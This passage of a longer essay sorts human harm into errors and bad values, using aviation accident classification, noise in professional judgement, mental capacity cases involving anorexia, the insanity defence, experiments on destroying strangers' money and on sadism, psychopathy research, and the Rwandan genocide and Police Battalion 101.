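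*Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, counts well-meant violations as human error but excludes sabotage, because the saboteur has achieved the damage he wanted. By that standard, a cruel act that goes to plan is not an error.

### Counting errors in aviation accidents

Accident investigators apply Reason's ideas through the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed in the 1990s. It has 19 categories on four levels. The lowest level covers the crew's unsafe acts, and the others cover the conditions they worked in, their supervisors and the organisation. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) describes decision errors as "thinking" errors and skill-based errors as "doing" errors. Skill-based errors include slips and lapses as well as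 poor handling of the aircraft. The other unsafe acts are perceptual errors, such as misjudging height at night, and violations.

*Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues, 2005) provides the largest set of results, covering 14,436 American accidents from 1990 to 2000. General aviation is mostly private and small-aircraft flying. The researchers trained seven flight instructors to use HFACS, and at least two of them independently classified the causes that official investigators had identified in each accident.

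| Unsafe act | All accidents | Fatal accidents | First human error in the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 79.2% | 80.6% | 61% |
| Decision error | 29.7% | 29.5% | 19% |
| Violation | 13.7% | 30.5% | 8% |
| Perceptual error | 5.7% | under 4% | 4% |

The first two columns add up to more than 100% because an accident can involve several kinds of unsafe act. The last column counts only the first error in each accident, since losing control of the aircraft may often be just the final result of an earlier bad decision. Wiegmann and his colleagues imagine a pilot who takes off towards a forecast thunderstorm, flies into cloud without being qualified to, becomes disoriented and then loses control. In that case, a decision error leads to the skill-based error. But even when they counted only the first error, most accidents began with a skill-based one.

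Violations were much more common in fatal accidents (30.5%) than in non-fatal ones (about 9%, inferred from the figures). The most frequent violation in fatal accidents was flying into cloud while relying on sight, followed by dangerous manoeuvres. Some of these pilots may have cared too little about their passengers, but many probably thought they would get through.

The pattern does not seem to be unique to the United States. Australian investigators classified their own country's accidents in the same way, and the only statistically significant difference between the two countries' fatal accidents was that decision errors were more common in the Australian ones, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

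We can't use these percentages to estimate how often bad values cause harm, because Wiegmann and his colleagues left out accidents caused by sabotage, suicide or crime, which are the clearest cases of people meaning to do harm.

### How far investigators agree

The flight instructors agreed on more than 85% of their classifications before discussing the rest. Other studies have found less agreement. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 trained people to classify 95 causes taken from real accident reports. Pairs of raters chose the same level (out of four) 85% of the time, but the same category (out of 19) only 69% of the time.

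Ergai also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.76 for routine violations, the kind that an organisation tolerates, but only 0.56 for skill-based errors and 0.46 for decision errors. So the raters agreed least about which causes were decision errors, even though they were reading short descriptions of causes that somebody else had already identified. For one of the 95 causes, 40% of raters chose decision error and 37% chose some type of violation, which means they disagreed about whether the person had broken a rule deliberately.

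Finding the causes as well as classifying them is harder still. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, gave 123 American naval aviators one of two accident scenarios and a military version of the system with 147 finer-grained codes. The aviators mostly agreed about which causes did not apply, but agreed poorly on the causes that at least half of them selected. Exactly half of those given one scenario thought the crew had ignored a warning.

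Burnham (2017), writing from the US Air Force Safety Center, cited results like these to argue that nobody had shown HFACS to be reliable. Shappell replied that the military's extra codes were to blame, and that a newer study with properly trained raters had found acceptable agreement. He had co-written that study, which was the published version of Ergai's. Both are partly right. The broad levels are fairly reliable, but the distinction between a faulty plan and faulty execution, which matters more for judging a person, is among the least reliable parts of the system.

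### Noise in professional judgement

Execution can also go wrong without anyone noticing a slip. A professional may consider a case carefully and still reach a different answer than a colleague would, or than they would themselves on another day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book *Noise*.

To measure noise in an insurance company, researchers wrote realistic cases and asked about 50 underwriters, who set the price of insurance, to price each one. They then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two, as Kahneman explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). If one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so they differ by 55%.

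According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between judgements was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the adjusters who decide how much to pay on claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10%.

Criminal sentences vary in a similar way. Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise* describes a study in which judges gave an average sentence of seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.5 years on the same case.

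It is tempting to think that high and low judgements cancel out. They don't, because an insurer loses money on the policy it sells too cheaply and loses the customer it tries to charge too much. A standard way of counting both losses is mean squared error, which squares the error in each judgement and takes the average. It divides exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means the average error, so it is positive if judgements are too high on average. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how far they scatter around their own average. The formula holds because each error is the bias plus that judgement's distance from the average. Squaring this gives the bias squared, the distance squared and twice the product of the two. When we average over all the judgements, the products come to zero because the distances above and below the average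 cancel out.

Suppose the right price for a policy is $10,000, and two underwriters ask for $9,000 and $17,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are −1 and 7, so the mean squared error is (1 + 49)/2 = 25. Their average price is 13, so the bias is 3. Each price is 4 away from that average, so the noise is 4. The formula gives 3² + 4² = 9 + 16 = 25, of which noise accounts for 16. If both had asked for $13,000, they would still have been wrong, but the mean squared error would have fallen to 9.

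We can measure the noise without knowing the right price. If the right price were $20,000, the bias would be −7 instead of 3, but the two underwriters would still be just as far apart. This makes noise unusually easy to detect. We can see that a burglar's sentence depends on which judge hears the case without settling what sentence the burglar deserves.

Differences between people's judgements may reflect their values rather than failures of execution. One judge may care more about deterring crime and another about reforming the offender, so the justice system can be inconsistent even when each judge sentences exactly as they intend. Differences between underwriters at the same company are easier to attribute to execution, because the underwriters are supposed to be pursuing the same aim.

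Variation within one person's judgements is better evidence of error than variation between people. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that people give different answers when they see the same problem twice without recognising it, and that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature. A judge who learned that she was harsher on hot days would probably not consider the heat a good reason for a harsher sentence.

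An absence of noise doesn't show that someone's values are good. A judge who gave every shoplifter a life sentence would be perfectly consistent. In the formula, her cruelty would appear as bias, which we can measure only after deciding what the right sentence is. Committees offer limited protection against bad values for the same reason. Averaging four independent judgements halves the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, so in the insurance example the expected total would fall from 25 to 13, of which 9 would come from bias. This agrees with Ngo's view that a few people together are less erratic than one but still not safe.

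### Political and military leaders

Presidents and generals are probably prone to slips and noise, since experienced pilots, doctors and judges are. Reason's warning about terrible results applies to them as well, because a leader's small error can do enormous damage. But the measurements come from people who do similar tasks many times, under rules that others wrote. Leaders seldom face the same decision twice, so nobody can measure the noise in decisions to go to war. Researchers could give many officials the same invented crisis and compare their answers, but any differences might come from the officials having different aims, as might be true of the judges.

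The aviation percentages are even less useful as a guide. Pilots handle the controls themselves and are usually among the victims if they crash, so nearly all of them want to land safely. Leaders mostly make decisions that other people carry out and suffer from. We therefore expect leaders to make fewer slips themselves and more mistakes, but we can't infer from the accident figures how many more, or how often a leader wanted the harm.

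Reason discusses some military commanders who broke the rules. Nelson ignored an order to withdraw at the Battle of Copenhagen and won. At Chancellorsville in 1863, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee divided his army in front of a larger one, which commanders are taught never to do, and he won too. Reason observes that people usually judge such decisions only by the outcome of the battle. Later that year Lee lost at Gettysburg. We can learn little from these results about how well he reasoned, and nothing about whether he should have fought for the Confederacy.

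A violation also requires a rule that the person has no authority to change. A ruler with the absolute power Ngo imagined could rewrite any rule that got in his way, so an investigator might find no violations, however badly the ruler behaved.

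## How the law tests decision-making ability without judging values

Doctors and judges often have to decide whether a patient who refuses treatment is able to make that decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to presume that an adult has capacity, the legal term for being able to make a particular decision. They cannot conclude that someone lacks capacity just because the person's choice is unwise. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate a decision.

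In 2015 a judge applied these rules to a 50-year-old woman, known as C, who had damaged her kidneys by taking an overdose and was refusing dialysis. She had always valued youth, beauty and an expensive way of life, and she did not want to grow old without what she called her "sparkle". Psychiatrists disagreed about whether she had capacity. The judge accepted that many people would think her decision unwise and some would think it immoral, but he ruled that she had capacity, and she died soon afterwards.

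### The four abilities

In the United States, clinicians took their idea of capacity from court rulings. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four abilities that judges had treated as relevant, and developed an interview to score them, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer explains the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, then asks questions and rates the answers. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* gives the range of scores for each ability:

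| Ability | What the patient has to do | Score | Closest part of the English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the facts about the illness and treatment | 0–6 | Understand and retain |
| Appreciation | Recognise that those facts apply to them | 0–4 | Understand, or use or weigh |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and their consequences | 0–8 | Use or weigh |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision | 0–2 | Communicate |

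The interview has no total score or official pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge how much ability is enough. Low scores for understanding and appreciation may indicate belief errors, and low scores for reasoning may indicate reasoning errors. Appelbaum and Grisso did not include separate scores for whether patients can act on their own judgement or for what patients value.

### Patients who did well on the test

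People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat and intensely fear gaining weight, and some starve to death. In 2003 Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart reported interviews with ten female patients aged 13 to 21. Most did well on the MacCAT-T, a test of the ability to make treatment decisions. They understood their illness and could reason about treatment, but some ranked thinness above survival, and one said she hadn't minded dying as long as she died thin.

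Tan and her colleagues suggested that such patients might have "pathological values", meaning values that come from a mental disorder and not from the person. A monk who fasts for his faith may also care little about survival, but on this view his priorities are not pathological if they don't come from an illness.

The finding was surprising because the MacCAT-T usually errs in the other direction. *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the research, points out that in dementia, depression and schizophrenia the test had identified more patients with limited competence than other methods, such as clinical judgement. In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, the philosopher Charland took the interviews as evidence for his earlier argument that the test is invalid because it ignores values.

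Ten interviews are too few to show how common such patients are. Elzakkers and colleagues later studied 70 women with severe anorexia, who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, psychiatrists judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, while the MacCAT-T results were 43 and 25. Women with diminished capacity tended to weigh less and to have less appreciation of their illness. The MacCAT-T therefore does detect diminished capacity in about a third of these patients, and the dispute is mainly about the others.

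### Why someone might refuse food while understanding the risk

Some clinicians think the interview misses failures of appreciation. *First, do no harm* argues that patients with anorexia are often good at reciting the risks of refusing treatment but don't see how those risks apply to them. This would be a belief error, and a patient who fully took in the danger might accept food. But such an error can't easily explain the patient who said she hadn't minded dying.

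Another explanation is compulsion, which resembles extreme weakness of will. *Problems of Control* traces this idea through English court decisions. In one, the judges described anorexia as an addictive illness that creates "a compulsion to refuse treatment". In another, a woman's fear of gaining weight overpowered all her other thoughts. A patient whom Hope and his colleagues interviewed remembered desperately wanting to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital. When she tried, her hands shook and she wanted to throw it across the room. Her values seem to have been sound, at least at that moment, but she couldn't act on them.

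If Tan and her colleagues are right about pathological values, a patient may know that starving will kill her, be able to eat, and still prefer to be thin. Treating her and seeing whether the preference disappears wouldn't show that her values were at fault, because feeding a starving person may improve her beliefs and reasoning and reduce her fear while it changes her values. Psychiatrists report that some patients are later grateful to the doctors who fed them against their will, but this gratitude has the same possible explanations. The reports also leave out patients who died and include fewer of those who stayed away because they resented the treatment.

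### Patricia

In the Court of Protection's *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025), Mrs Justice Arbuthnot had to decide whether to lift a 2023 order that doctors should not force-feed a 25-year-old woman with anorexia. Another judge had made the order in line with Patricia's wishes. Patricia had had anorexia since she was about ten, and when the case began she weighed about 19 kilograms, as much as many five-year-olds. Her parents and aunt wanted the order lifted because they thought she would soon die.

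The evidence about Patricia supports all three explanations. She told her doctors that she had been at that weight for a very long time and had not died yet, which suggests that she didn't appreciate the risk. In January 2025 she helped to design a plan for eating 1,200 calories a day, but after eight days she could no longer keep to it. She wanted to gain enough strength to live with anorexia, not to be completely cured. She also has autism and a condition that makes her resist demands, which may have contributed.

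Nobody disputed that there was reason to believe Patricia lacked capacity, and Arbuthnot found that she lacked it. One psychiatrist had testified that values produced by the illness "do not originate from the person's authentic self". Arbuthnot accepted his view of what was influencing Patricia, but said it would be hard to separate an authentic self from an anorexic one in someone who had been ill since childhood. Arbuthnot found that Patricia's values had always been entangled with anorexia.

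Once a judge finds that someone lacks capacity, the judge must decide what is in that person's best interests, taking their wishes and values into account. Arbuthnot thought the likely harms and benefits of lifting the order were nearly equal, but she lifted it to give Patricia a chance of survival. A month earlier, in the Court of Protection's *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF & Anor* (2025), Mr Justice McKendrick had decided differently. He agreed that FF, another patient with anorexia, lacked capacity, but ruled that feeding her by force would be futile and highly burdensome, according to the summary *Case (Non-forcible treatment of anorexia)*.

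Patricia returned to court in July 2026. By then she was in a psychiatric hospital, where staff were restraining and sedating her twice a day to feed her through a tube. In the Court of Protection's *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)* (2026), Mr Justice Peel found reason to believe that she still lacked capacity. But he explained that a separate law, the Mental Health Act 1983, lets doctors treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient has capacity. To challenge the feeding, she would have to seek judicial review, according to Hill Dickinson's *Court of Protection considers interaction between Mental Health Act and Mental Capacity*. The law therefore protects the freedom to make unwise decisions much more securely for someone like C, who was refusing kidney treatment, than for someone whom doctors can detain and treat for a mental disorder.

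The question of capacity matters even more if doctors may help patients with anorexia to die. Jennifer Gaudiani and colleagues have proposed a diagnosis of "terminal anorexia" for patients over 30 who have persisted with good treatment, have capacity and understand that stopping treatment will kill them. They would let these patients choose palliative care or assisted dying. *Terminal anorexia, treatment refusal and decision-making capacity* argues that doctors should reject the category. In March 2025, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anorexia, the Court of Protection and the changing calculus of decision-making* reported heated arguments over whether the assisted dying bill then before Parliament would cover people with anorexia.

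### Whether "use or weigh" can be neutral

A patient who knows she will die without food and still refuses it may have failed to weigh that fact, or she may have weighed it and decided that thinness matters more. An assessor who assumes that survival should come first will always suspect that she failed to weigh it.

Some evidence suggests that assessors do reason this way. In Patricia's case, an expert said that some patients' resistance to gaining weight comes from their disorder, and is therefore evidence that they can't weigh the importance of gaining it. *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) argues that a court's reasoning was circular and would mean that anyone with the diagnosis lacked capacity. In a British survey, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents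 agreed at least slightly that having anorexia almost certainly compromised a fictional patient's competence to refuse treatment, although she could understand the risks intellectually.

*Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* reports a survey of 73 members of Japanese mental health review boards about a similar case. Of the 25 who thought the patient lacked capacity, 22 gave the desire to be thin or the fear of obesity as the reason. The other 48 thought the patient had capacity, but 40 of them still said doctors should not respect the refusal.

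An assessor can avoid this circle when patients have other values that conflict with their refusal. Patricia texted her aunt that she didn't want to die and wanted to walk up mountains. The court could conclude that refusing food was a mistake by her own standards, without deciding whether life matters more than thinness. But Patricia also valued her anorexia, and her doctors said it was part of who she was. Before it could say that the wishes in her text should prevail, the court had to decide which of her wishes better represented her.

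In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) assess whether patients can use their values, to try to avoid judging the values themselves. A patient must have values, be able to access them, reason with them and act on the result. A severely depressed man who doesn't care what happens to him may fail the first requirement, while the woman who couldn't eat the melon failed the last. Someone with a rare condition that makes a healthy leg feel alien might pass even if he wanted a surgeon to amputate it, because he could reason that losing the leg would end his distress.

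Harcarik and colleagues would judge that someone lacks capacity only if the impairment is substantial and comes from some dysfunction of the mind or brain, so as to protect people whose values are merely unusual. They leave assessors to judge what counts as substantial. They note that most people with addictions have capacity, even though they often act against their own judgement. Appelbaum has objected to adding such criteria without evidence that different assessors would reach the same conclusions, and Harcarik and colleagues admit they have no such evidence yet.

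Their approach also implies that a patient who calmly and consistently prefers thinness to life, and can act on that preference, may have capacity. No published judgment in England and Wales has found that a patient with longstanding anorexia had capacity to refuse food. This could be because judges won't accept such a preference, or because cases usually reach court when the patient is already dangerously malnourished. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins would give up strict neutrality and let assessors find a lack of capacity when there is good evidence that someone is making a serious mistake about their own good and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Assessors could then find that the consistent patient lacks capacity, but they would need a view of what is good for the patient.

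### The insanity defence

Criminal courts have to separate disorder from bad values when a defendant has harmed someone. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot the prime minister's secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. After a jury acquitted him, senior judges set out the M'Naghten rules. Under these rules, a defendant has a defence of insanity if a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing the nature of his act or knowing that it was wrong. The standard example is a man who strangles his wife believing that he is squeezing a lemon.

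In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, proposed a broader test. It would excuse a defendant who, because of a mental disease or defect, lacked "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to make it conform to the law. The test covered failures of control as well as knowledge. Many American courts adopted it, but it lost support after a jury applied it in 1982 to acquit John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. In 1984 Congress removed failures of control from the federal test. Critics doubted that psychiatrists could tell whether a person had been unable to resist an impulse or had simply not resisted it.

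Neither test excuses someone merely for having bad values. If the man thinks he is squeezing a lemon, we cannot tell from his wife's death how much he cared for her. If he knows what he is doing and kills her for her money, we blame him because he was indifferent to her life, so that indifference can hardly excuse him too. Otherwise, the people who cared least about their victims would be the easiest to excuse. The official who approved the cheaper water treatment would have no defence if she knew that forty people would die and did not mind.

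The philosopher Susan Wolf challenged this in 1987 with the invented case of JoJo, whose father is a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father and, as ruler, imprisons and tortures people on a whim. He does what he wants and approves of his own desires. Wolf argued that he is not fully responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. She compared her standard to the M'Naghten requirement that a defendant know right from wrong. But courts usually ask only whether the defendant knew that the law or other people condemned the act, and many cruel people know that.

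The ALI's drafters also worried that criminals might use their own records as evidence of illness, so they excluded any abnormality "manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct". Without this rule, a man's repeated burglaries could help to prove that he had a disorder, which would then excuse the latest one. The drafters were thinking mainly of psychopaths, but the exclusion may have little effect on them, since a psychiatrist can usually point to other signs, such as a lack of remorse.

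Critics of the anorexia decisions object to similar reasoning, in which judges treat refusing food as a symptom of the illness and then use the illness to invalidate the refusal. Judges may be more willing to accept this reasoning in anorexia cases because it allows doctors to try to save the patient's life, whereas in a criminal trial it would acquit the burglar.

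## Cruelty and atrocity once errors are set aside

A burglar who knows what he is doing and doesn't care about the people he robs has no legal excuse, and correcting his beliefs or reasoning might not stop him. To find out how common such indifference is, researchers need situations in which people can harm a stranger and no mistake, pressure or prospect of gain would explain the harm. Economists have tried to create such situations with small sums of money.

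### Destroying a stranger's money

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) paid 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, every student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to the student. Each pair stayed together for eight or ten rounds.

In one version, partners could see exactly how much of their money had been destroyed, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the other, the experimenters also removed a random amount, up to €1.60, so victims usually couldn't tell whether to blame their partner or chance. Students destroyed money in 39.4% of those decisions. In both versions, destruction rose sharply in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had restrained students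 when their partners could see what they did.

They attributed the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledged other explanations. Envy of a richer partner is a poor explanation, because students who had earned less were no more destructive. But some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to.

Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review the many later versions of this game and express the possible motives in a formula. Slightly simplified, a player destroys money when

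α + βδ + r + s > c

α is the pleasure of the act itself, δ is the amount of damage, and β is the pleasure the player takes in each unit of damage. r is the wish to hit back at a partner who has done harm or is expected to, s is the satisfaction of getting ahead of the partner, and c is the cost of destroying the money. Only α and β represent a liking for harm. If only one player can destroy money, that player has nothing to fear from the partner, so r is zero.

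Much of the destruction may then disappear too. Abbink and de Haan ran a game in which a player could wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to respond. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power. When only one had it, nobody used it. In a similar experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck first when both could, compared with 4% when only one could. Most of those who had struck chose a purely defensive option when it was available. These players were afraid of each other, like the American voters who would break democratic rules because they expected their opponents to do so first.

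Other experiments found some destruction even without that fear. According to Jeon and Mago, 15.5% of players in one study used a one-sided power to destroy, as did about 11% in a recent online study of more than 400 Americans. Destruction was free in the American study, so c was zero and even the slightest liking for harm could have led someone to destroy. The 11% is therefore evidence of how many people had such a motive, but not of how strong it was. Some people will pay to destroy, but they usually have other reasons as well. In a single-round game where destroying money cost a fifth of the amount destroyed, 25.8% of players did so when they could hide it, but more than half of them expected their partners to do the same.

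Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of the cases where they could. They found no sign that journals had inflated the figure by preferring dramatic results. We shouldn't read it as the share of people who are cruel, because it includes feuding games, where players could hit back repeatedly and the rate reached 60%, and games in which some players started out poorer than others. The one-sided experiments, with rates from 0 to 15.5%, are a better guide to how much cruelty remains once errors are set aside.

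### Enjoyment and boredom

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for people who enjoy causing harm. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them a choice of killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill dropped live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder, which made a crunching sound even though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

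About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs and another 27% chose to help kill them. Those who chose to kill had the highest average scores on a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Among students with high scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did something else.

But every job on offer was unpleasant, so some students may have killed bugs to avoid cleaning toilets. The link between sadism scores and job choice was also fragile, since it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs (p = 0.036, compared with 0.10 without the adjustment).

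In a second experiment, Buckels and colleagues let 71 students blast a fictitious opponent with unpleasant noise during a computer game. The opponent never blasted them. Among students who could blast easily, those who scored high for sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts. Other students had to earn each blast by counting letters in a page of nonsense text. Of the personality traits compared, only sadism was associated with doing this extra work, and the association was weak after controlling for the other traits (p = 0.08).

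If these results are right, they are direct evidence of faulty values. The students knew that their opponent had done nothing to them, they had time to change their minds while counting letters, and some of them worked for the chance to cause pain. But the experiments had so few participants that they are better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are.

Boredom may explain some of the apparent sadism. In *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues (2021) deliberately bored some participants. In one experiment, 129 people watched either a 20-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps, with three named maggots and a coffee grinder beside them (Young 2022, *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*). Only 13 people put maggots in the grinder, and 12 of them were watching the waterfall. In later online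 experiments, people could change a stranger's pay. When they could either raise or cut it, boredom led only people with high sadism scores to cut it more. When they could cut it but not raise it, boredom had this effect even on people with the lowest scores.

This casts some doubt on the money-destroying games, which often give people little else to do. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer found in *What Drives Destruction?* (2016) that destruction fell almost to zero when players had another activity at the same time, or when the instructions emphasised that the players owned the money jointly. Abbink and Sadrieh had surrounded the choice with tedious work so that students wouldn't feel the experimenters expected them to destroy money, but that work may have bored them.

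A wish to please the experimenter seems a less likely explanation. In a study in rural Namibia that Jeon and Mago describe, 29.8% of people destroyed money when the other participants couldn't identify them but the experimenter could. The rate was 19.4% when the experimenter couldn't identify them either, which might suggest that some people were trying to please the experimenter. But the rate was lowest, at 15.8%, when people had to tell the experimenter in person what they had done.

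Boredom helps explain when people harm others, but it doesn't make the harm an error. Someone who cuts a stranger's pay for a moment's excitement knows what they are doing. They may not want the stranger to suffer, but they care less about the stranger's pay than about a small relief from boredom. That is a fault in their values, though an employer or an army might prevent most of the harm by giving people something better to do.

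### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. If psychopaths understand that their crimes are wrong and don't care, they are a clear example of people with sound beliefs but bad values.

Some early research suggested that psychopaths don't understand the difference between moral wrongs and breaches of convention. Most people think that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is wrong only because of a convention, while hitting the waiter would be wrong whatever the rules were. Even three-year-olds can make this distinction. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychologist James Blair found that a small group of psychopaths tended to treat every violation as wrong even if someone in authority permitted it. But prisoners may say that everything is wrong to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni,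 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told offenders beforehand how many of the acts were wrong only by convention, so that condemning everything would not help. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores then did no worse than others at telling the two kinds of act apart.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record, all of them men in the Netherlands. Some dilemmas involved harming one person at a distance to save several, such as switching a runaway trolley onto another track. Others required direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, and the groups did not differ significantly. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand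 right and wrong but don't care.

The paper's title claims more than the evidence supports. With only 14 psychopaths, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also asked "Would you do it?", which is a question about conduct rather than right and wrong. That distinction can matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits in students were related to what they said they would do but not to what they thought acceptable. Cima and colleagues' dilemmas also did not measure whether the men cared. The researchers inferred a lack of concern from the men's crimes and weak emotional reactions.

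Larger studies suggest that psychopathic people's moral judgements differ only slightly from other people's. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.16 on trolley-style dilemmas and 0.10 on tests of how people justify their moral decisions. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. A separate analysis found preliminary evidence that psychopathic people have different moral concerns, and in some of the studies they cared less than others about harm and fairness.

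Trolley dilemmas may also conceal differences in people's motives. Someone who would kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the five or very little about the rule against killing. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, used dilemmas designed to separate these motives and found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral rules. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. Psychopathy did affect people's judgements when the questions were specifically about causing emotional distress.

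*Beyond Trolleyology* discusses the most useful experiment for separating beliefs from values. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits know the rules and reject them, their answers should be unusual only when they give their own view. The results suggested that their own standards are unusual and that they also somewhat misjudge society's standards. So both their values and their beliefs may be at fault, although the participants were ordinary Americans recruited online, not violent criminals.

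Weakness of will may contribute as well. The usual checklist for diagnosing psychopathy gives points for impulsiveness as well as for lack of remorse, so two people with the same score may commit crimes for different reasons. Some critics doubt that the diagnosis picks out a distinct group. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues in a book that there is very little science behind it (reported in The Marshall Project, 2025). Elsewhere, he argues that research offers little evidence that psychopaths are unable to make moral judgements. If he is right on both points, we can't excuse people with the label on the grounds that they don't understand morality, or assume that they are all indifferent to it.

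### Neighbours who killed in Rwanda

Sadists and psychopaths are too rare to account for mass killing, which often involves large numbers of apparently ordinary people. Other people influence behavior even in the money-destroying games. Jeon and Mago describe experiments with more than 10,000 people in which destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when participants decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. In Slovakia, adolescents who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim was Roma. When their peers behaved peacefully, they treated Roma and other victims almost alike. Karakostas and colleagues found that people also destroyed more when someone in authority pressed them to.

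The political scientist Scott Straus studied these influences in the Rwandan genocide. In 1994 Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days, while the government was fighting a mainly Tutsi rebel army. He estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), he interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed.

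Most of them said they had got on well with their Tutsi neighbours before the genocide, and few described long-standing hatred. They spoke more often of pressure from other Hutu, who threatened to punish men for refusing to join in, and of fear that the rebels would kill them. Straus concluded that war, fear and pressure mattered more than prior hatred, though he thought a small core of especially violent men did much of the killing.

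If the men were telling the truth, several components were at fault. The rebels were a real threat, but the belief that all Tutsi farmers and their families were helping them was false. Some men may have inferred it from the fact that most rebels were Tutsi, which would be a reasoning error. Others apparently knew that their neighbours were harmless and killed them because they were afraid to refuse. If they still judged that they ought to refuse, that was weakness of will. A man who believed he would be killed for refusing may instead have judged that he had to save himself, and many people would have done the same.

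But convicted killers have an obvious reason to mention fear and pressure instead of hatred. Omar McDoom partly avoided this problem by studying where people lived in one Rwandan community. He found that people were more likely to have taken part if they lived near others who did, which supports Straus's emphasis on social influence. We can't tell from this whether the neighbours threatened them, persuaded them or made killing seem normal.

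Fear also can't easily explain the murder of infants. Propagandists said that Tutsi who had escaped as children decades earlier had come back as rebels, so a frightened man might have believed that a baby would grow up to attack him. Yet even if he had been right, most of us would think he cared far too little about the baby. Correcting his belief might have saved the child without making him care more about the child.

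### The men of Police Battalion 101

Two historians reached opposite conclusions about the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg. Both historians relied largely on the same statements, which the men made to West German investigators in the 1960s. On 13 July 1942 the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told the men they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He was visibly upset, and said any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. The battalion killed around 1,500 people that day, though some men slipped away or asked to stop once the shooting had begun.

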